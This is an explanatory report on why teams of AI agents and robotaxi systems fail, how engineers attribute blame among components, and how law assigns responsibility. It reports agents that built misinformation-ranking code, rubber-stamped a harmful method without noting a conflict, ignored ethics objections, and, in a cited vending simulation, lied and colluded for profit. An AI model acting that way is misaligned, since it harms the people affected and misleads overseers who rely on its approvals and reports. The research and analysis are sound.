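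Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancy team structures, with 3 to 16 agents arranged in hierarchies, around a central agent, as equals or at random. The arrangement made little difference, although hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both scores. Changing the structure therefore looks like a weak remedy, at least in the consultancy. The agents' instructions had more effect. A larger share of agents told to ignore ethics lowered the ethics score and raised the business score. For every team that mixed these agents with others, some team with only one kind of agent did at least as well on both scores.

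### How the ethical limit disappeared

The transcripts suggest two causes. One is that dividing the task separated the work from the limit. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents asked only for a financial projection or a web search usually completed it without considering its purpose. A single agent always had the whole request.

In one run of the news task, the team's documentation said that the program should minimise misinformation. A different agent wrote the ranking code, which gave each article the score

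0.7 × (misinformation score) + 0.3 × (confidence)

and put the highest scores first. False stories made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% in a single-agent run whose formula reduced an article's score when it was likely to be false. The team's formula would make sense for a list of articles that a moderator should check first. The coder may have misunderstood what the ranking was for, rather than choosing views over truth. The coders shared a codebase, so any of them could have compared the documentation with the code, but none corrected the mismatch.

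The other cause is that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents busy with their own subtasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. A team could also continue without members that refused to take part. Suppose an agent refuses a certain request 80% of the time. Working alone, it turns the client down in 80% of runs. If ten such agents decide independently, at least one is willing in

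1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%

of runs. Agents built on the same model will tend to refuse the same requests, so the real effect is probably smaller, but a team that works around refusals needs only a few willing members.

Other agents gave in to harmful proposals, adding warnings instead of rejecting them, which Shen and colleagues attribute to their training to be helpful. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that would maximise misinformation. The colleague had already written a more balanced method, but it approved the request without mentioning the conflict. The company would then have a record of an approval, which could make the program look safer than one that nobody had reviewed.

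### Whether newer models solve it

The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
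| News recommendation | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |

The gap nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, the newer model raised the ethics scores of single agents and teams by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap did not change.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed little gap. This is only partly reassuring, because GPT-4.1's ethics scores were low even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format. OpenAI didn't train its models on Claude's constitution. When Shen and colleagues graded the two models against OpenAI's own published rules, they found differences in only some scenarios, including the bank's request. The effect is therefore real for some models and tasks, but the experiment gives no reason to expect it in every team. The tasks were chosen because they set profit against ethics, so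 they don't show how often ordinary work goes wrong.

A follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026), tested five Anthropic models on the same kinds of task. All four researchers had worked on the first experiment, and no independent group seems to have repeated it yet.

In the sepsis task, the agents had to choose between two goals because they could not meet both. The goals were to catch at least 95% of the sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The budget pays for only 14 treatments, so even a perfect program would have to miss half the cases. Meeting the 95% target would mean catching 27 of the 28, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

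With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, a team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted from one task how a team would perform on the other, and a more capable model did not guarantee a smaller gap.

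The team's set-up also affects the results. Opus 4.1's sepsis gap was about 15 points in the first experiment and 5 in the second, where the team was organised differently. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for another company's team.

### Giving one agent responsibility for the whole

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams behave more like the single agent. Their ordinary team had a project manager and eight coders who couldn't message each other. The table shows how much each change improved the safety score, averaged across the five models. One point means that the share of sepsis cases caught rose by one percentage point, or that the share of false articles fell by one.

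| Change from the ordinary team | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all nine agents | 13 | 4 |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 5 |
| One coder made safety lead | 26 | 2 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 32 | 9 |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 | 12 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and was allowed to change any file in it. Combining a safety lead with a written specification helped most reliably, although it only partly closed the news gap for Opus 4.6. Review by the manager, other coders or agents with no other job did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

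A likely reason is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A coder assigned one module may never run the complete program on real data, and if it notices patients going untreated, it may treat that as another agent's job. The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm or tried to fix it. After they adjusted for these three factors, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4.

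On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the advantage only from 12 points to 10, so something else must explain most of that gap. The sepsis result doesn't prove that testing and fixing caused the advantage, because the researchers assigned the team structures at random but only observed the testing and fixing. Agents that test more may also be more careful in other ways.

Staying within an assigned task is often right, because an agent that rewrites others' work uninvited could do a lot of damage. The safety lead avoids this problem because the role carries explicit authority to step in. Waymo's Field Safety Committee has a similar role.

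The single agent is also a debatable standard. The teams with a lead and a specification caught more sepsis cases than the single agents did, and so went further over budget. Most people would probably approve of that in a hospital. But a company that gives its agents two incompatible goals leaves them to decide which matters more, and the company still needs to make that decision itself even if a team design moves the balance towards safety.

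### Separating the writer from the checkers

The agents in these experiments went wrong partly because each had only some of the information. Waites (2026, *Artificial Organisations*) argues that deliberately withholding information can make a team more reliable. Accountants and auditors work separately so that a company doesn't have to trust either completely, and Waites applies this idea to a system that writes documents.

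The Composer agent drafts the text. The Corroborator checks the draft against the sources for unsupported claims. The Critic judges whether the argument is clear and complete but can't open the sources, so it can't use them to fill in what the draft leaves out. The software enforces this restriction, which a human reviewer might break. A draft that fails either check goes back to the Composer.

Across 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabricated material. The system completed 69% of the tasks, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision and at a cost of about 29 cents each. Quality scores rose by an average of 79% between the first draft and the accepted one. In one case, the Composer was assigned a literature review that the available material could not support. It first invented content, but after five rounds of feedback it declined the task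 and suggested alternatives, without being instructed to do either.

These are observations of a working system, and Waites says they call for a controlled experiment. Without one, it isn't clear that the separation caused the improvement. A single agent told to check and revise its own draft four times might have done as well, and so might a Critic with full access to the sources. The 79% covers only accepted documents, which had to satisfy the checkers, so some improvement was almost certain. The 52% is how often the Corroborator raised an alarm, which equals the fabrication rate only if its judgments were correct. All the agents used one family of models, Claude 4.5, and the tasks included writing the paper that describes the system.

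The results are still compatible with the failures of review in the other experiments. In Waites's system, each checker reads the whole document and looks for a particular kind of fault. In the software teams, reviewers approved one piece of work at a time, and each piece could be acceptable even though the complete program sent sick patients home. The kind of fault may also matter, because the Corroborator can compare a sentence with its source, but no source gives the number of missed sepsis cases that a budget justifies. A useful next experiment would test Waites's design on the sepsis task, with one checker that has only the safety goal and the results of the finished program.

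### A catalogue of failures

Many team failures have nothing to do with ethics. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) noted that teams often perform little better than single agents on standard tests. To find out why, they had experts study the step-by-step records of several popular systems. They sorted the failures into 14 kinds, in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor checking of results. The collection of records later grew to 1,642.

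*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the catalogue to teams that estimate probabilities. In one team, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking that the earlier ones had found any evidence. Protecting disagreement would have helped the first team but not the second, which needed a check on its evidence. The paper suggests that engineers may be able to predict a team's likely failures from its design, but a few matching cases are weak evidence for this.

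The catalogue describes systems built on models that are now old, so its frequencies are probably out of date even if its categories still apply. A newer paper, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), classifies how discussions between agents break down, but it covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. If agents ignore each other just as often when they get the answer right, ignoring a message may not cause the errors. Deciding which agent caused a failure is even harder than classifying the failure.

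*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, argues that these failures are familiar. It finds that the 1,642 records fit almost perfectly into the problems that organisation researchers believe every organisation has to solve. A well-known 2014 list by Phanish Puranam, Oliver Alexy and Markus Reitzig has four such problems: dividing the work, assigning it, rewarding people for it and giving them the information they need. The news program that promoted false stories would count as a failure of information, because the agent writing the code had apparently not understood what the ranking was for. The untested sepsis program would count as a failure of assignment, because nobody was assigned to test the whole program.

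A nearly perfect fit is less impressive than it sounds, because categories this broad could cover almost any failure, including Zillow's and Uber's. The list is more useful for reminding someone designing a team to ask, before work starts, who will test the whole product. It doesn't answer such questions, and the INSEAD paper acknowledges that solutions may differ between people and AI agents. For example, a bonus can motivate an employee to check a colleague's work, but an agent needs an instruction, different training or a colleague assigned to do the checking.

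### A shop run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which agents ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had one agent, nicknamed Claudius, manage the stock and prices of a refrigerator and some baskets in the San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked Claudius into selling items below cost.

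For the second phase, they used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. They also added two agents. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set sales targets and approved financial decisions. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

Cash, the chief executive agent, probably contributed little to this. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused. On some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Cash failed as a check on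 Claudius for much the same reason that Cruise's collision detector failed.

An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. On another occasion, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that a human employee had been elected to the post, and the people running the experiment had to reverse it.

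A simple procedure helped more. Claudius had to check the price and delivery date of a new product with its research tools before quoting either. The prices it quoted rose and the delivery times lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic also considers Clothius a success, partly because its job was clearly separate from selling snacks. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't establish how much each change contributed, because the models also improved over the same months and the staff gradually lost interest in haggling.

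Anthropic suspected that many of the remaining problems came from training models to be helpful, which made the agents act like a friend rather than a business. That explanation may already be out of date. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that a later model, Claude Opus 5, lied and colluded to make money in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. A simulation with no real customers may encourage such behaviour, but if it carries over to real shops, a chief-executive agent that only limits discounts and pushes for sales would be checking for excessive generosity instead of dishonesty.

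## Finding which component caused a failure

When a robotaxi enters a closed lane, or a team of AI agents writes a program that sends sick patients home, the company has to decide what to change. The component where the failure appeared may only have passed on another component's mistake. Investigators therefore collect the records, reproduce the failure, and correct one component at a time to see whether the failure goes away.

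### Logs, replay and substitution

Engineers first need to put every component's log on one timeline. If the planning computer's clock runs 0.2 seconds ahead of perception's, a planning decision can appear in the logs after a detection that planning had not yet received, and engineers may wrongly conclude that planning failed to respond to a detected pedestrian. Numbering each message lets engineers check which detections planning had received when it made the decision.

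Engineers then feed the recorded inputs into the same software versions and check that the failure happens again. If they test corrected software that brakes earlier, the recorded images after that point no longer match the car's position. A simulator has to generate the rest of the scene, including other drivers' reactions, so the result depends partly on how realistic the simulator is.

Once engineers can reproduce a failure, they can use counterfactual replay, which means replacing one component's output with the correct one, keeping everything else the same and running the scene again. If the failure disappears, it depended on that component's error. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues applied this idea to a program that captions photographs. One component listed what was in the photo, a second wrote possible captions from the list without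 access to the photo, and a third chose the best caption. Paid online workers corrected each component's output by hand, and workers also rated the captions before and after the corrections. Correcting the first component improved the results by 18%, the second by 3% and the third by 27%. The designers had assumed that the first component mattered more than the third.

Some corrections made the captions worse, just as a better obstacle detector can make a car more dangerous. For a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first component wrongly listed a computer. When the list was corrected, the second component wrote about a person instead of a teddy bear, because a teddy bear in glasses was an unlikely phrase in its language model. Substitution measures how a correction would affect the current system, so it doesn't always show whether a component made a mistake. In *Safe AI Should be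 Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue for building AI from several limited components, partly because engineers can trace a failure to one of them and repair it without upsetting the rest. The teddy bear example suggests that repairing one component can sometimes cause errors in another.

Researchers have automated parts of this search for self-driving software. The tool in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) identifies a faulty component and one of its messages. In tests with real bugs and planted faults, it always found the right component but sometimes picked a message next to the right one, possibly because repeated runs differed slightly. *ACAV* (2024) works from accident recordings and found several connected causes in 105 of 142 accidents. In 15 accidents with the same planted planning fault, for example,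 the car also went out of control, partly because the decision to overtake required a high speed.

Engineers may have no scenario to replay, so *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for heavy vehicles that uses only the incident recording. This is quicker than replay, but it produces a list of suspected causes that nobody has tested. The paper also cites a study of 221 bugs in robot software, in which failures often involved several components even when the fix changed only one file.

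### What the company must have recorded

The records must include what each component received as well as what it produced. If dispatch sent a car into a traffic jam, engineers need the travel time estimate dispatch had at that moment, even if routing corrected it a minute later. They also need the software and map versions, the thresholds and operating limits in force, and the video any remote assistant was watching.

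Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs of language-model agents, along with every agent's instructions, inputs and raw tool responses. A language model found the failing step in 30% of runs when it had all of this and the agents' outputs, but in 17% when it had only the outputs.

Even a record that looks complete may not replay correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. Copies restored from these states diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that as well made every copy match.

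The restored copies had always agreed with each other and the final score was the same in every case, so neither comparing the copies nor checking the score would have revealed the fault. Engineers should therefore replay the run unchanged and compare the replay with the original, step by step, before they correct anything. Exact replay may be impossible with a language model hosted by another company, in which case they have to run the original and corrected versions many times and compare how often each fails.

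### Two errors and one accident

Suppose a car has two sources of information about closed lanes. Perception detects cones, and a map lists planned closures. One night perception misses the cones, the map is out of date, and the car enters a closed lane.

How much each error contributed depends on how planning combines the sources. Under a cautious rule, planning treats a lane as closed if either source reports a closure, while a permissive rule requires both to report one.

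| Errors | Cautious rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays out | Stays out |
| Perception only | Stays out | Enters |
| Map only | Stays out | Enters |
| Both | Enters | Enters |

Under the cautious rule, correcting either error would have kept the car out, so each component looks fully to blame. Under the permissive rule, correcting one error changes nothing because the other is enough by itself, so neither component looks to blame. Philosophers call this second case overdetermination. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) describes how both problems arise when each agent is scored by how much it could have improved the outcome alone. The scores can add up to more than the whole loss, or to very little if agents would have had to change together to reduce it.

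The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, avoids this. Each component's share of the blame is the change its error makes when errors are added one at a time, starting from none, averaged over every possible order.

| Order in which errors are added | Cautious rule | Permissive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, then map | Perception 0, map 1 | Perception 1, map 0 |
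| Map, then perception | Perception 1, map 0 | Perception 0, map 1 |
| Average | ½ each | ½ each |

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) defends this method by setting three conditions and showing that only the Shapley value meets all of them. The shares must add up to the group's total blame, renaming the components must not change their shares, and if a component's error makes more difference in every combination, that component must not get less blame.

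But the even split doesn't show which changes would prevent a repeat. Under the cautious rule, engineers can correct either component, so they can choose the cheaper fix. Under the permissive rule, they have to correct both or change the rule. Suppose perception misses 1% of closures, the map omits 5%, and the errors are independent. Out of 10,000 closed lanes, a car would enter about 5 under the cautious rule and 595 under the permissive one. Halving perception's misses would reduce the 595 only to about 548. Switching to the cautious rule would prevent 590 entries, although the car would also avoid more open lanes. The Shapley value doesn't point to this change, because it gives planning no blame for applying its rule correctly.

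Other measures do separate the two cases. In *Responsibility and blame*, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given error. If that number is k, the error's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). In the lane example, each error scores 1 under the cautious rule and ½ under the permissive one. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces losses by financial agents, also looks for the smallest set of messages whose repair removes the loss. In the same lane example, that set contains one message under the cautious rule and two under the permissive one.

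The smallest repair is the better guide for engineers. The Shapley value is more useful when people have to divide a cost, such as a repair bill shared by two companies. Ferey and Dehez apply it to legal cases with several wrongdoers in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*.

### Automated failure attribution

Ordinary software often stops with an error message where something went wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a language-model agent can carry on after a mistake and produce a wrong result many steps later. Finding the mistake in long logs takes people hours, so researchers have tried using language models to do it.

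Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, with the responsible agent and step marked by hand. They tested three methods, in which a model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a decisive error, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

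*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do better with no special method. The method in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a map of which earlier steps each step took information from. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked a film in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method identified the second agent's step by following the links back from the answer.

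| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | Who&When, hand-built systems | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | Who&When, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text sample | 85.4% | 80.3% |

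The percentages for the hand-built systems are consistent with a test of only 28 logs, in which one answer would change the score by 3.6 points. The highest scores come from *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures that researchers made by replaying successful runs and inserting an error. The researchers therefore know exactly where each error is, but inserted errors seem easier to find. When Deng and colleagues gave the same model the whole log without their method, it identified the right step 69.7% of the time on *Who&When Pro* and 17.9% on the older test. Most of the rise from 52.7% to 80.3% therefore probably comes from the change of test.

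Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a likely reason. For one type of agent in the newer dataset, a simple word-based classifier found the error in all 311 runs while reading each step in isolation, so the wording of the step must have revealed the error. The agent's written reasoning also stopped at the error in all but one run. Models trained on these examples scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. A company that trains its own model to find failures should therefore test it on failures that arose naturally.

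People don't always agree on which step caused a failure either. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues had three experts mark the failing steps in 289 logs, and the experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one analyst might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. Definitions of the cause differ too. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake and misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the missed check, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' definition the cause is the earliest mistake.

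These systems are good enough to suggest where to look in thousands of routine failures, but identifying a component from a log is still a guess about whether correcting it would have prevented the failure. Replaying the suspected step can test that guess. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, replay raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, so it did not make up for a poor list of suspected steps.

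*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes the wrong thing to blame for a failure. It describes a scheme that sorts 41 kinds of failure by the interaction where the fault began and the component that needs repair.

### Accidents without a faulty component

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes this objection further. Her method, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint on the whole system. Components that all meet their specifications can still cause an accident together.

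One of Leveson's examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The probable cause was that unfolding the legs set off the touchdown sensors, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew the legs could produce such signals. The software met its written requirements, which did not include ignoring these signals.

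An investigation using STAMP starts with the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. Investigators then draw the control structure, which runs from regulators and managers down to the software. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what information it had, and why its action seemed reasonable at the time. For the San Francisco power cut, they might ask who was responsible for keeping the number of requests within what the remote assistants could handle.

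In the lane example, the specifications might allow perception to miss 1% of closures and the map to omit 5%. If the planning specification contains the permissive rule, every component can pass its tests while the car enters hundreds of closed lanes. The specifications lack a rule that a car may not enter a lane that any source reports as closed. Looking for a component that broke its specification would not reveal this gap, because none did.

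Automated checks have the same limitation. *AgentRx* (2026) looks for the critical step in an agent's log by checking which constraints the agent violated. An engineer can inspect the resulting evidence, but the tool may have nothing to check if the company's rules omit a constraint.

One weakness of STAMP is that after an accident, someone can nearly always think of a rule that would have prevented it. A company that adds every such rule may end up with cars that hardly move. Engineers can guard against this by testing each proposed rule in a replay of the accident, to check whether it would have prevented the accident, and then in replays of several thousand ordinary trips, to measure how often it stops a car for no good reason.

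### Whether some accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better rules could prevent every accident of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he began after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that components can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Perrow called these accidents normal, though they may be rare, because they follow from the system's design.

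Extra safety devices may not help, since each adds possible interactions. Managers also face conflicting demands, because people on the spot need to use their judgment to handle complexity, but tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses. Perrow thought no organisation could do both well, and recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, disagreed with Perrow. In the 1980s they studied "high-reliability organisations" that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On the carriers, orders came down through the ranks in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Constant training made this switch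 possible, which suggests that Perrow's dilemma is less strict than he thought.

Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of near misses behind an apparently excellent record and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better. A good record is weak evidence because disasters of this kind are rare. Leveson objects that the Berkeley cases were less tightly coupled than Perrow's, since an aircraft carrier can usually suspend flying. She adds that reliable software can still be unsafe, because it can do the same dangerous thing every time.

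A robotaxi fleet is loosely coupled on an ordinary afternoon, because another car can replace one that stops. It becomes tightly coupled when hundreds of cars compete for the same road, chargers or assistants, because one delay then quickly causes others. The Berkeley findings apply better to the staff, who can rehearse a power cut and have authority to stop new rides without waiting for a manager, than to software that changes with every update.

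### Choosing where to look

Counterfactual replay is the best place to start when the failure repeats and engineers can tell what each component's output should have been. They should correct components both one at a time and in pairs, or they will miss overdetermined failures. Nine components form only 36 pairs, while testing every combination would take 512 runs.

STAMP becomes more useful when every component's output met its specification, or when a failure returns after a repair. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again in October 2026, after the June software fix. Better cone recognition might prevent another entry, but the recurrence is also a reason to examine who decides that a repair has worked and what evidence they require.

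Perrow's advice fits a harder case, in which incidents have different causes but the same conditions make each one large. If a power cut, a fireworks crowd and a flood all leave dozens of cars blocking streets, a separate rule for each will not cover the next kind of event. The company would do better to allow fewer cars into areas with few exits and keep more charge in their batteries, even though both measures lose money on ordinary days.

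## Who is held responsible when a failure crosses components

Replaying a crash can show engineers which change would have prevented it, but it doesn't settle who owes the victim money or whether anyone deserves blame. The map supplier, the planning engineers and the manager who approved the release may each have made a decision that looked reasonable at the time.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) applies the idea to oil spills and bank failures. Punishing individuals can be unfair to people who could not have prevented the harm, while punishing only the organisation treats everyone in it as equally guilty or equally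 innocent.

When a learning machine fails, there might be nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible for it. Society would then have to give up these machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility that traditional ideas cannot close.

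This seems too strong for a robotaxi company. Waymo's engineers may not have foreseen that a new prediction method would send cars past stopped school buses, but they knew that updates can cause new failures, and they chose how to test this one. Thompson similarly argues that executives can be responsible for a mistake they didn't foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely.

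### Blaming the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputation of an automated system by taking the blame for a failure they had little control over.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and operators estimated it from a tank reading that was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

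Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots stalled the plane. At one point, one pilot was pushing the nose down while another pilot was pulling it up, and the controls didn't show either of them what the other was doing. Under the certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed, because nobody had certified how well the software and the pilots worked together.

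Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, nearly two years after the first, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also had no way of knowing the machine had malfunctioned. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form just after a highly publicised accident.

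Remote assistants are exposed to blame for the same reason. The assistant who answered "No" about the school bus in Austin is easier to identify than the people who wrote the question and decided how much weight the car should give the answer.

### Holding the organisation responsible

List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. A company has goals, forms views about its situation and acts on them, and social scientists cannot explain its behaviour without treating it as an agent. It can therefore be responsible for harm that no member could fairly answer for alone. List gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppy safety procedures throughout the company, but no individual was held responsible to a degree that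 matched the disaster. The company itself could have been held responsible for the rest.

On this view, individuals can still be responsible, but only if they carried out the harmful act knowingly and freely, authorised it, or designed the organisation or system that produced it. List suggests that AI systems could one day be responsible too, if engineers make them capable of moral reasoning. Until then, regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if someone has agreed to take on the liability.

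Thompson is less interested in whether a company is a moral agent, since a government can fine it either way. He adds that people inside the company always bear the consequences of a fine and have to make any reforms. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, considers demanding compensation or fines from a group of humans and AIs as a whole.

Other philosophers deny that AI creates a new responsibility gap. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that it reduces to the older problems of many hands and collective agency. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks there are too many responsible people. On his account, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lorry driver who hits a child through bad luck still owes the parents an explanation,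 and would be callous to walk away. When an autonomous lorry hits someone, the software engineers, testers and compliance staff may all owe an explanation too.

This describes a robotaxi crash better than the idea that nobody is responsible, but it is less practical for a victim's family. They don't want 200 explanations from engineers who can each describe only a small part of what happened. The company is better placed to give one answer and to pay.

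The engineers may also have an excuse when either of two errors would have caused the accident by itself. Each team can then say that correcting its own error would not have prevented the accident. Thompson rejects this excuse because anyone who accepts it from one person has to accept it from everyone involved, and then nobody is responsible.

His own remedy is to name people in advance who must look for flaws in the organisation's design and correct them or recommend corrections. If they fail, everyone knows whom to blame, however many people contributed to the accident. These overseers should be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best information usually comes from colleagues. Waymo's Field Safety Committee presumably knows a great deal about the cars, but it is part of the company. A state regulator is independent but gets much of its information from the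 company.

### After Tempe, the driver was convicted

The first public judgment of Uber's 2018 crash came within days. According to Elish, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators had not yet published anything about the software.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it handed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's chief prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

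In 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Fox News reported that her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used, which would mean she was neglecting one part of her job to do another.

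Vasquez was partly to blame, because her task was to watch the road and she looked away. But Uber had chosen a design that relied on her in an emergency, and the criminal case held nobody responsible for that choice. To convict Uber, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the company committed a crime, which is harder than showing that it managed safety badly, whereas the evidence against Vasquez was on video.

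### After San Francisco, the fines were for incomplete disclosure

Regulators treated Cruise very differently after its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. A Nissan had hit her first, and its driver fled.

| Date | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspends its permits for driverless testing and service |
| November 2023 | Cruise stops driving nationwide and recalls 950 cars; its chief executive resigns |
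| May 2024 | News reports put its settlement with the pedestrian at $8 million to $12 million |
| June 2024 | California's passenger-transport regulator approves a $112,500 penalty |
| September 2024 | The federal road-safety regulator imposes a $1.5 million penalty |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine |

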